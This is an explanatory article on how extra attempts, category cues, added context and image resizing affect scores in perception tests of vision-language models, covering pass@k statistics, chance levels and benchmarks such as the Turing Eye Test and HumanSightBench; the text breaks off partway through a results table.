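# Extra attempts, category cues and added context in tests of what AI models can perceive

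## Why might a model fail a perception test it could pass?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test its perception by asking it questions about pictures and counting the right answers, and they test models that take sound in much the same way. A low score sometimes reflects a capability gap, meaning that the model lacks the ability, and people often read it that way. But wrong answers can also come from the way the evaluator ran the test. Evaluators can check for this with elicitation measures, which are changes to the test that let a model show an ability it already has without teaching it the task.

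Take a constructed example. A photograph shows a valley with a few houses, and the ridges, tree lines and shadows on the hills behind them form the letters H, O, P, E. An evaluator sends it to a VLM with the question "What is in this picture?" The answer key holds "hope". The model replies "a mountain village", and the evaluator records a zero. Any of these could lie behind it:

- Nobody told the model that the picture hides a word. "A mountain village" is a perfectly good answer to the question as put.
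- "Hope" was the model's second guess, and a second attempt might have brought it out.
- The model did not know this kind of picture, so nothing prompted it to treat hills as possible letters. One solved example might have been enough.
- Software between the evaluator and the model shrank the photograph, and the letters did not survive.
- The reply was correct and the scorer rejected it. Perhaps the full text ran "A mountain village. The hills behind it spell HOPE", and a script kept only the first sentence.
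- The model cannot perceive the word.

All of these explanations produce the same score of zero, but only the inability to perceive the word is a capability gap. Several can also apply at once. For example, a model that reads such pictures unreliably might pass with a large image and a hint but fail with a small image and no hint. Knowing the steps between the photograph and the score helps to tell the explanations apart.

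### From photograph to reply

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three components in a modern VLM: a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder usually cuts the image into small square patches, perhaps 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Further layers adjust each vector using the others, so that it also carries information about the patch's surroundings. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents the general design as one in which a small network then converts these tokens into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words.

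Detail can disappear at several points along this route. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all. Averaging reduces these to a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. A thin ridge that forms one stroke of the H can be lost when it is averaged with whatever lies beside it.

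Many VLMs handle large pictures by splitting them into tiles and encoding each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) points out that patches in different tiles therefore cannot exchange information inside the encoder. This hardly matters for a street sign that fits in one tile, but it might for a word that runs across a whole landscape, because its letters can fall in different tiles and only the language model can then join them.

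Resizing comes before all of this. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the open model LLaVA-1.5 takes every picture at 336 by 336 pixels. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, describes fine textual detail as a casualty of such fixed sizes, which newer models with variable resolution are supposed to preserve. Commercial models have rules of their own. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to the company's Claude models, includes a warning that automatic downscaling can make text less legible. OpenAI lets the sender choose a level of detail, and the default differs from model to model. Here is what becomes of a photograph of 3840 by 2160 pixels under some of these rules:

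| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, models before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 2048 × 1152 | 2,304 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 144 |

Claude's patches measure 28 pixels a side and OpenAI's measure 32, so their patch counts are not quite comparable. Google's *Media resolution* guide instead sets a budget of about 280 to 2,240 tokens per picture in Gemini 3 and 4, with a default of 1,120. Sound gets 25 tokens per second at every setting. An evaluator who gives the same image to three companies' models may well be testing them on different versions of it.

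Once the visual tokens are in place, the language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token here being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a complete reply is the product of these steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | image, question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

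The software around the model then either takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy selection, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Random drawing can produce different answers to the same question about the same picture. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the answers vary by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they add up to one.

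Suppose for simplicity that the first token determines the whole reply, and that the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first token of "a mountain village", 0.3 to "hope" and 0.1 to "houses". Greedy selection returns "a mountain village" on every run. At a temperature of 1, "hope" appears in about 30% of runs. At 0.5 this drops to about 20%, and at 2 it rises to about 33%. So the second most likely answer in the valley example could have a fairly high probability and still never appear in a test that takes a single greedy answer per item.

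Testers could avoid the randomness of sampled answers by reading the model's probabilities directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, recommend this for tests of linguistic knowledge. They compared the probabilities that models assign to sentences with the models' answers to questions about those sentences, and the probabilities generally did as well or better. They conclude that failing to answer such a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. However, companies often withhold the access this method needs. OpenAI removed the option of obtaining arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before the paper was accepted. Asking the same question many times gives only a rough estimate of the probabilities, but it works with any model that samples its answers.

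### Scoring a free answer

Multiple-choice replies are easy to mark, but free answers need a marking rule. The simplest is exact match, where a reply counts only if it matches the answer key character for character. Evaluators usually relax this rule by ignoring capitals, standardising numbers and applying a few string rules. Even then, a correct reply such as "the word is hope" can be marked wrong when the key is "hope". A list of accepted aliases helps when one thing has several names (puma, cougar, mountain lion), but only if evaluators thought of those names beforehand.

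VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, takes its key from ten people per question. A reply a earns

Acc(a) = min(number of people who gave a ÷ 3, 1)

so agreement with three of the ten already earns full marks. Vo credits the rule with reducing the effect of careless annotators and of synonyms. It does not remove the problem. If eight people had written "village" under the valley photograph and two had written "hope", a model that answered "hope" would get two thirds of a point. "A mountain village" would get nothing, because nobody used exactly those words.

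The remaining option is to give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and have it judge whether the reply matches the reference answer. This handles paraphrase far better than string matching does. But *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judging models often rely too heavily on the reference answer, even when it is correct, and that this distorts the standard they apply, particularly in models trained to reason at length.

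Scoring errors can badly understate or overstate a model's performance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) collects cases from tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in software. In one part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, broken scoring code understated performance by 28%. In the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer service, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Neither test measures perception, so these figures may not apply to tests that do.

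### Performance and competence

A wrong answer does not always mean that an ability is missing. Cognitive scientists usually describe this gap using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what somebody does with it on a given occasion. A student who knows the material can freeze in an exam, and one who knows nothing can pass by cheating. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines.

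In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) restate the distinction between performance and competence without referring to knowledge, so that it can apply to a language model. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that when a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it memorised the answer or exploited a shortcut, but when it fails, they hardly ever ask whether something other than incompetence got in the way. Psychologists routinely ask both questions about people. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers have a respectable motive, which is to avoid crediting models with human abilities on thin evidence, but they think this replaces one bias with another.

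Three kinds of obstacle can make a model fail a perception test it could pass, and all three have plausible counterparts in the valley photograph. First, the test can require something besides perception, such as working out that the evaluator wants a word and not a description. Second, the model can have too little computation available, so it may fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. Third, one mechanism inside the model can interfere with another. In small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), researchers found that a general method had already formed while memorised answers still interfered with the output. Similarly, a well-trained mechanism for describing scenery might override a weaker one for reading letters, though this is only an analogy.

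The linguist Roni Katzir, whose argument Hu and Levy discuss, rejects the distinction for models and holds that a language model's failures are failures of competence. He argues that people who stumble over a sentence can recover when they have longer to think, whereas for a language model "further time and resources are of no use". Katzir wrote that in 2023, and his argument is now much weaker for reasoning, since models do improve when they can write more before answering. It holds up better for perception. If the encoder lost the letters, the model can't recover them by writing more, unless it can crop the picture and look again.

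Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Resizing easily meets both conditions. The missing hint is harder to classify because the answer depends on the ability being tested. If that ability is reading letters formed by terrain, then guessing the evaluator's intention is a separate matter, and a hint removes an obstacle. If it is noticing hidden writing unprompted, which is what someone screening images for concealed messages would care about, then a hint gives away part of the task. The evaluator must decide which of these abilities the test is meant to measure before interpreting a score of zero.

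Too much leniency is also a serious worry, because almost any system will look able if testers give it enough help or excuse enough of its failures. A model told that the hills hide a four-letter word that begins with H and means optimism can answer without looking at the image. This is leakage, help that lets a model find the answer without perceiving the image or sound. If a model gets a list of ten words and may submit ten different answers, its chance level (the score that guessing would earn under the same help) is 100%. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, face a version of this problem when they train small classifiers to detect what information a model holds. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough classifier may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer out of the model.

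Vo describes two ways test designers guard against models answering correctly without using the image. VQA v2 often pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers, so the wording alone cannot settle it. POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't there, asks about particular objects, many of them absent from the picture, and tracks how often the model says yes. Testers who give a model extra help should similarly check how well it scores with that help but without the picture.

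An evaluator can apply four elicitation measures to the valley photograph. The first is to allow several attempts and count the item as solved if any answer is right. The second is a category cue, which states the kind of answer expected, here "a hidden word", without revealing the answer. The third is to add context to the prompt, such as a solved example, a rule or a description of the input. The fourth is to change the input by enlarging, shrinking, blurring or cropping the photograph. None of these measures fixes a faulty scorer, which requires somebody to read the replies it marked wrong.

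## How much does a score rise merely because more answers are allowed?

Suppose an evaluator sends the valley photograph five times instead of once, and counts it as solved if any reply is "hope". At a temperature of 1, "hope" has a 30% chance on each run, so the chance that all five replies miss is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the item passes about 83% of the time. Some of this rise is informative, because greedy selection would never have shown the word. But a program that guessed words blindly would also score higher with five tries than with one, so the evaluator needs to know how much the score would have risen from guessing alone.

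### Estimating pass@k

Let pᵢ be the probability that one sampled answer to item i is correct. If the samples are independent, k of them all miss with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Over T items,

pass@k = (1/T) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

and at k = 1 this is just the average of the pᵢ, the single-attempt score. The powers have to come before the averaging. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems on which one sample from OpenAI's Codex model passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples the first two are practically certain to pass and the last reaches 39%, so pass@100 over the three is about 80%. Anyone who averaged the three rates first and put the result (36%) into the formula would get 100%.

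Nobody knows pᵢ exactly, so testers estimate it from a limited number of samples. They could draw k answers and check whether any is right, but each item then contributes a bare 0 or 1, and the total swings a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues draw n samples per item instead, usually many more than k (they used 200, for k up to 100). They count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

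where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The top of the fraction counts the choices that contain only wrong answers, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k that would have missed.

If two of a model's 32 replies for one picture are correct, its single-attempt score is 2/32, or 6.25%. There are 201,376 ways to choose five of the 32 replies, and 142,506 of these (70.8%) contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 29.2%. Allowing five answers multiplies the score by almost five, even though the replies are the same.

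Putting 6.25% straight into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 27.6%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method gives too low an estimate on average. It amounts to drawing five replies from the pool of 32 and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same wrong reply can come up twice. The error shrinks as the pool grows, so a model can look better simply because it was sampled more often.

The formula with C(n, k) has no such bias. Any k of the n samples, chosen before they are run, all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction averages over every possible choice of k samples, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ.

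### Samples, lists and retries

"Five attempts" can mean different procedures. With independent samples, the model answers the same prompt five times without seeing its earlier answers, so it may well repeat itself. With an N-best list, it gives five different answers. With retries, it is told that its last answer was wrong before it tries again.

The valley photograph, with its probabilities of 0.6 for "a mountain village", 0.3 for "hope" and 0.1 for "houses", shows how much this matters. Allow the model two answers:

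- Two independent samples include "hope" 51% of the time.
- One retry gets there 78% of the time, if the model drops the rejected answer and rescales the other two.
- A list of the two most probable answers always includes "hope".

Real models don't follow this pattern exactly. A model told that its answer is wrong may repeat it. When a model writes five answers in a single reply, each depends on the ones before it, and they may not be its five most probable answers. Telling a model that it is wrong also gives it information from the answer key, which on a yes-or-no question is enough to reveal the correct answer.

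The chance level also depends on how the guesses are made. Suppose there are M equally likely answers and the guesser cannot see the picture. The probability that at least one of k independent guesses is correct is 1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵏ. For a list of N different guesses, the probability is N/M. It is the same for a guesser who gets N tries and never repeats a rejected answer.

| Possible answers | 5 samples | List of 5 | 32 samples | List of 32 |
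|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 41% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 5% | 28% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The number of possible answers matters more than whether the tries are samples or lists. Five tries at a four-way multiple-choice question provide almost no evidence, but luck adds only half a percentage point when a model gets five tries to name an object from a thousand possibilities. A category cue moves a test up this table because it reduces the number of possible answers.

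Real answers are seldom equally likely, and this usually helps a model that guesses. If many of the hidden words in a test are "love", "hope" or "peace", a model allowed three guesses can give those words every time and get all of those items right. Running the model without the picture, but with the same number of attempts, shows how much it can score by guessing.

These chance levels give a rough estimate of how much of a gain comes from guessing. If a test has ten possible answers, a model that can read 20% of the pictures and guesses evenly on the rest will score 28% with one attempt, 53% with five samples and 60% with a list of five. The formula (S − g)/(1 − g), where S is the score and g is the chance level, gives 20% in all three cases. This correction is crude because it assumes that a model either sees the answer or sees nothing. A model that makes out an H and an E but can't read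 the word will guess better than chance, so the formula will overestimate the share of pictures it can read.

### What lists were meant to forgive

N-best lists come from speech recognition, where they served as an intermediate step. Applying knowledge of grammar and meaning to every possible sequence of words took too much computation, so in *The N-Best Algorithm* (1989), Chow and Schwartz used sound and simple word statistics to produce a short ranked list of whole sentences, which slower components could then rescore. In their example, the speaker said "Set chart switch resolution to high". The recogniser ranked "Set charts which resolution to five" first and the correct sentence fifth.

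In a test of 215 sentences, the correct sentence was among the recogniser's top 24 candidates in 99% of cases, with an average rank of 1.8. When Chow and Schwartz removed the word statistics, about 20% of the correct sentences were missing from the list. The recogniser did not need to know grammar, because another component was expected to apply it and choose from the list.

The top-5 rule in image recognition was meant to avoid penalising algorithms for correctly naming objects that the answer key left out. ImageNet's yearly competition used 1,000 categories and more than a million images, and labelling every object in every image would have cost too much, so each image got one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. An algorithm has no way to determine which of the two is the label.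 The organisers therefore let algorithms name up to five objects per image and counted the image as correct if one of them matched the label.

Under top-5 scoring, a system that sees a terrier but can't tell which breed can list five terrier breeds and be marked correct if one is right. The ImageNet challenge organisers at first also used a top-1 score and a measure that penalised wrong answers more the further they were from the correct category. All three ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone. Top-5 error then became the standard measure for comparing systems with people. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first result to beat a human top-5 error of 5.1%, but warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

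Most perception tests that allow several answers have no later component to choose among them, so the evaluator chooses using the answer key. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k this way, as the score of the best sample when an oracle picks it. In their tests of Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, one sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Taking 100 samples and keeping the one with the highest average token probability solved 44.5%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 100 passed gave 77.5%. The model's own ranking therefore accounted for about 7 points of the 40-point rise, and the other 33 required an evaluator who could already recognise a right answer.

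### Two models with the same single-attempt score

Two models that both score 10% with one attempt can score very differently with 32. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt at every picture, 32 attempts raise its score to 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. If a model is always right on a tenth of the pictures and always wrong on the others, its score stays at 10%.

The even model may perceive every picture weakly, in which case a larger image or a clearer question might help. It may also perceive nothing, because a model guessing blindly among ten possible answers would produce exactly the same numbers. More attempts won't help the all-or-nothing model, and its evaluator would do better to look at what the solved pictures have in common, perhaps large letters or strong contrast. A model can produce this pattern without perceiving anything too. If it always answers "hope", it will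 be right on every attempt at the pictures that hide that word and wrong on all the others.

A test with one answer per picture can't separate the two models, since each gets about a tenth of the items right. With two answers per picture, the even model is right both times on 1% of the items and the all-or-nothing model on 10%, so the test begins to separate them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) pairs pass@k with a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. At k = 5, pass^k is 0.001% for the even model and 10% for the all-or-nothing model.

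They also separate the uncertainty of an average score into a part from repeated attempts at the same item and a part from differences between items. More attempts reduce only the first part. With 100 pictures and 32 attempts at each, the standard error on the 10% score is about half a percentage point for the even model. If the pictures are treated as a sample of similar pictures, the standard error for the all-or-nothing model is 3 points, the same as with one attempt at each picture.

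### Luck at large k

For any success rate above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes it a misleading measure of what a model can solve. Its main example is a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, a model without special training for the task solved all of them. By the formula above, guessing uniformly at random among 30 values would find the answer to 66% of the problems within 32 tries, and to practically all of them within 256.

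They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of items on which the model's success rate is at least τ, a threshold between 0 and 1. Raising the threshold excludes items the model solves only occasionally. For the even model, Cover@τ is 100% up to a threshold of 0.1 and zero above it. For the all-or-nothing model, it is 10% at every threshold above zero.

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these values. For one item, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is zero at p = 0 and has slope k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so it equals the integral of that slope from 0 up to p:

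1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ

Integrating up to p is the same as integrating all the way to 1 and counting only the thresholds that p reaches. Averaged over all items, the share that reaches τ is Cover@τ itself, so

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ

The weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ add up to one. At k = 1 they are all equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 32, thresholds below 10% carry 97% of the weight. The even model therefore scores 97% despite failing completely at every higher threshold.

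The same trade-off appears in trained models. Dragoi and colleagues tested models after several kinds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. On unfamiliar maths problems, the GRPO and GSPO methods produced nearly equal single-attempt scores, 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO model solved more problems in at least a fifth of its attempts (22.7% against 20.3%), but the GSPO model solved more in at least four fifths (15.4% against 12.0%). On one set of probability problems, the untrained model solved the most problems when the required success rate was below 1%, but far fewer once it reached 2.5%.

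Cover@τ can still reward guessing. On four-way multiple choice, a blind guesser is right a quarter of the time on every item, so it gets full coverage at a threshold of 20%. The threshold must therefore be higher than the chance of guessing correctly in a single attempt. Even then, a model that always gives the same answer passes the items where that answer happens to be right. Sample size also limits the measure, since 32 replies are too few to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 2%.

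### The case for counting rare successes

Rare successes are the evidence that matters when testing whether a model has an ability at all, so the measure used should not discard them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that average scores can underestimate a model that would solve a hard problem given more samples. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, likewise argue that pass@k tests whether a correct line of reasoning is anywhere among the model's possible outputs, however unlikely.

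Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. Models trained this way scored higher at k = 1, but as k rose, the models without this training caught up and passed them. On one maths test, a large model without the training led by about 9 points at k = 128. During one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the models better at finding answers they could already reach.

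The researchers checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses. For maths, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On 25 such problems from a school-level set, the untrained model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24. For the tests with pictures, they first removed the multiple-choice questions, then read the reasoning on a sample of the hardest items and found a sound solution for 7 of 8. So at least some of these rare successes were not lucky guesses.

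Their broader conclusion is disputed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite in models that use tools, where the trained model's lead grew as k increased. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the result varied with task and model size. It also warns that pass@k depends on the sampling settings, and calls it "informative but not exhaustive" as a sign of what a model can reach.

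The basic argument for pass@k still holds despite the dispute, provided that luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer, which depends on how many answers are possible. Suppose a model reads "hope" correctly once in 32 attempts. If the picture could have hidden any of 5,000 words, 32 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 0.6% of the time. If the evaluator offered only ten words, they would include it 97% of the time, so the correct answer would be almost no evidence that the model saw the word. Yue and colleagues' other safeguard, reading the model's reasoning, is harder to apply to perception because a one-word answer comes with no reasoning. An evaluator could ask where each letter is and compare the reply with the picture.

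In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recommend allowing between 2 and 32 attempts (k), because larger values reward repeated guessing and blur the differences between models. That seems a sensible default for reasoning tasks, but no single limit suits every test. Five attempts are too many for a multiple-choice question with four options, while a few hundred might be fine for an open question with very many possible answers.

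### What repeated failure rules out

Now suppose that all 32 attempts at a picture fail. If the true success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)³². Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 8.9%

so at 95% confidence, 32 misses exclude only success rates above about 9%. A model that reads the picture once in every twenty attempts would still miss all 32 times in 19% of such tests. The corresponding limits for other numbers of attempts are:

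| Misses in a row | Success rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 5 | above 45% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 32 | above 8.9% |
| 100 | above 3.0% |
| 256 | above 1.2% |

For more than about ten misses, 3 divided by the number of misses is a close approximation. The first row is a problem for ordinary benchmarks, which often test each item only once. A model that gets the picture right nine times in ten could still give a single wrong answer.

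No number of failed attempts can show that a model's success rate is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@256 as an approximate boundary of what a model can solve, and counts the problems that further training brings inside it. But a problem outside that boundary is only one that the model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Whether a 1% success rate would count as having the ability is a separate question that can't be answered by arithmetic.

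The limit also applies to a picture the evaluator chose in advance. If a model has a 9% success rate on each of 100 pictures, it will fail all 32 attempts on about five of them by chance. It would be a mistake to pick out those five afterwards as things the model cannot see.

The 8.9% limit applies to the success rate under the test's settings, including temperature. A low temperature pushes the rate of every answer except the most likely one towards zero. In the valley example, the 30% for "hope" falls to 3% at a temperature of 0.2 and to about one run in a thousand at 0.1. At 0.1, all 32 samples will be "a mountain village" about 97% of the time. The samples are still independent and the limit is still correct for the model at 0.1, but it provides almost no evidence about the same model at a temperature of 1.

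Higher temperatures also take probability away from right answers that were already the most likely, so the best setting depends on k. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best with a single sample and 0.8 with 100. Models also differ in how much their outputs vary at the same temperature. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's outputs less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its outputs varied as much as the untrained model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the untrained model's. An evaluator can check for too little variation by counting the different answers among the 32. If there is only one, the test has mostly measured the model's most likely answer.

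## What happened when perception benchmarks allowed more attempts?

In July 2025, researchers gave 15 models 32 attempts each at pictures much like the valley photograph, and their scores stayed close to zero. In November 2026, another group gave newer models three attempts at a broader set of visual questions, and the best model solved about two thirds of them. Both results depend on the test rules as well as what the models can see.

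### Thirty-two attempts at a hidden word

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry*, introduced the Turing Eye Test, which has four tasks that they describe as trivial for people:

- HiddenText has 150 generated scenes in which the shapes form a word.
- 3DCaptcha has 150 strings of five random letters and digits, drawn as curved wireframes.
- ColorBlind has 150 dot patterns like those in a colour-vision test. Each hides two characters among distracting dots of similar colours.
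- ChineseLigatures has 40 invented glyphs, each of which fuses several Chinese characters into a word or phrase.

The 15 models included OpenAI's o1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With one attempt per image, 58 of their 60 scores across the four tasks were zero. With 32 attempts, 52 were still zero, and the highest was 5%, or two of the 40 ligatures. No model read any captcha, and only one model read a hidden word, in one of 150 pictures. These models date from mid-2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

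If a model misses a picture on all 32 attempts, its success rate on that picture could still be as high as about 9%. But a model that scored zero on HiddenText missed on all 4,800 attempts across the 150 pictures, which puts its average success rate below about 0.06% at 95% confidence. This limit holds even if some pictures are harder than others. The model could still have a 9% chance on one picture, but only if it had almost no chance on the rest.

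Having to get all five characters right doesn't explain the zeros on the captchas either. If a model read each character correctly 30% of the time, and its errors varied between attempts, it would get the whole string right about once in 400 attempts, or about a dozen times in 4,800.

On ColorBlind, the few successes could easily be luck. The best model solved 1.33% of the images, while a program that guessed pairs at random would solve at least 2.4% within 32 tries, because digits and capital letters form at most 1,296 pairs.

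Gao and colleagues sampled most of the models at a temperature of 0.3, which could have hidden some ability. For example, a model might give the right word a probability of 5% at a temperature of 1 and a single wrong answer the other 95%. The chance of getting the right word at least once in 32 samples would then be only 0.2% at a temperature of 0.3, but 55% at 0.8.

An appendix reports the same test on 12 of the models at a temperature of 0.8. Of the 48 scores with 32 attempts, 13 were above zero, compared with 8 for the same models at 0.3. The highest was still 5%. Gemini solved two ligatures at the lower temperature but none at the higher one, which suggests how noisy these small numbers are. So the low temperature may have hidden a few successes, but it doesn't explain the overall result.

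### From a flat curve to a perceptual limit

If a model's score stays flat as it gets more attempts, that shows only that repeating the same test rarely produces a right answer. It doesn't show which step fails, so it doesn't establish Gao and colleagues' claim that the problem must lie in perception rather than reasoning.

Their own ligature results are a counterexample. The curve is nearly flat there too, yet they observe that models can make out the component characters but still fail to turn them into a familiar phrase. They accept that this task probably needs reasoning as well as perception.

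Gao and colleagues also gave three models three solved examples with each question. This made almost no difference on HiddenText and 3DCaptcha, where the largest gain was three hidden words out of 150, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, with 32 attempts. Gemini improved more on the ligatures, from one to three out of 40 with a single attempt and from two to eight with 32. Gao and colleagues call the overall effect "virtually no improvement", which seems to understate the ligature result. The examples may have shown Gemini how the glyphs work, and may also have shown it what kinds of phrase to guess, such as wishes for a happy marriage. A run with the examples but without the test picture would help to separate the two effects.

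Shrinking the HiddenText images worked far better than repeating the question. Gao and colleagues tested four models on progressively smaller versions. Accuracy gradually rose, except that Claude's fell again at the smallest sizes. At very low resolution, the scenery disappears and the word looks like ordinary printed text. Blurring the images without shrinking them also helped up to a point, but less than shrinking did. So these models could read the words in some form, and their failure was specific to the full-size pictures.

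A training experiment provides the best evidence that the failure was perceptual. Gao and colleagues trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model from the same family, on three of the tasks. They left out the ligatures because training data were hard to make. The table shows the percentage scores with one attempt and with 32.

| Part trained | HiddenText | 3DCaptcha | ColorBlind |
|---|---|---|---|
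| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.3 |
| Language model only | 0 / 2.67 | 0 / 0 | 0.67 / 14.00 |
| Connector only | 0 / 5.33 | 0 / 0 | 1.33 / 6.67 |
| Visual encoder only | 86.67 / 94.67 | 94.00 / 98.00 | 87.33 / 98.67 |
| Encoder and connector | 82.00 / 94.67 | 95.33 / 97.33 | 99.33 / 99.33 |
| Everything | 90.00 / 94.67 | 95.33 / 98.00 | 77.33 / 79.33 |

Training teaches the model the task, so it is not a form of elicitation, and the 86.67% does not show an ability the untrained model already had. It does show that the words were still detectable after any resizing before the encoder, since the trained encoder could find them. When only the language model was trained, it still read no hidden words on the first attempt, which suggests that the untrained encoder passed on very little that the language model could use.

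Some information may still have got through. When only the language model was trained, the ColorBlind score with 32 attempts was 14%, well above the roughly 2% to 5% expected from guessing pairs at random. A model that could sometimes recognize one of the two characters and guess the other would produce a result like this.

Gao and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. In the two Qwen models they examined, the encoder's heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the characters or only fragments of them. This fits the training result, although such heat maps don't show what a model has recognised.

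The evidence on HiddenText supports a perceptual failure at full size, at least in the Qwen models. The flat curve ruled out unlucky sampling, but the training and resizing experiments were needed to locate the problem. An evaluator who finds a flat curve should therefore stop adding attempts and change something else about the test.

### One success in three

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 short-answer questions about everyday visual tasks, such as counting, tracing lines and reading labels. Most of the team works at ByteDance, whose own model is among the eight they tested. They wanted questions that are easy for people and hard for models, and a question had to pass five checks, which they call gates:

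- The wording is clear about details such as what to count and how to treat objects cut off by the edge of the image.
- Only one answer is correct.
- The image alone supports that answer.
- Three adults, working separately, all give the right answer. They have 60 seconds per question and may zoom in but not edit the image.
- Nobody can infer the answer from the text without the image.

After these checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered easily. They do not name the models they used, give the threshold or say how many questions they removed, so readers cannot tell how much this screening lowered the scores. The effect could be large. Suppose a model can solve 90% of 10,000 questions that people find easy. If the screening removes 7,124 of the questions the model solves, the model will score 65% on the remaining 2,876. Su and colleagues therefore warn that their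 scores do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

Each model then got three attempts per question, and the question counted as correct if any attempt was right. A second language model compared the answers with the answer key. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%. Every model scored lowest on Grounding, a category that consists mostly of counting questions.

All three human reviewers had to answer a question correctly, while a model needed only one correct answer in three attempts. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 87.5% under that rule, but 12.5% if all three attempts had to be correct. Su and colleagues could still keep a question that a reviewer got wrong if they judged the error to be an isolated slip, but only after another independent review. Any comparison between a model's score and the reviewers' agreement needs to account for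 the difference in rules.

The paper and its appendix give only pass@3 scores, but these still put limits on single-attempt accuracy. Each solved question had one, two or three right answers, so average accuracy over the three attempts must be between a third of the pass@3 score and the pass@3 score itself.

| Model | Pass@3, all questions | Pass@3, counting | Possible average accuracy, all questions |
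|---|---|---|---|
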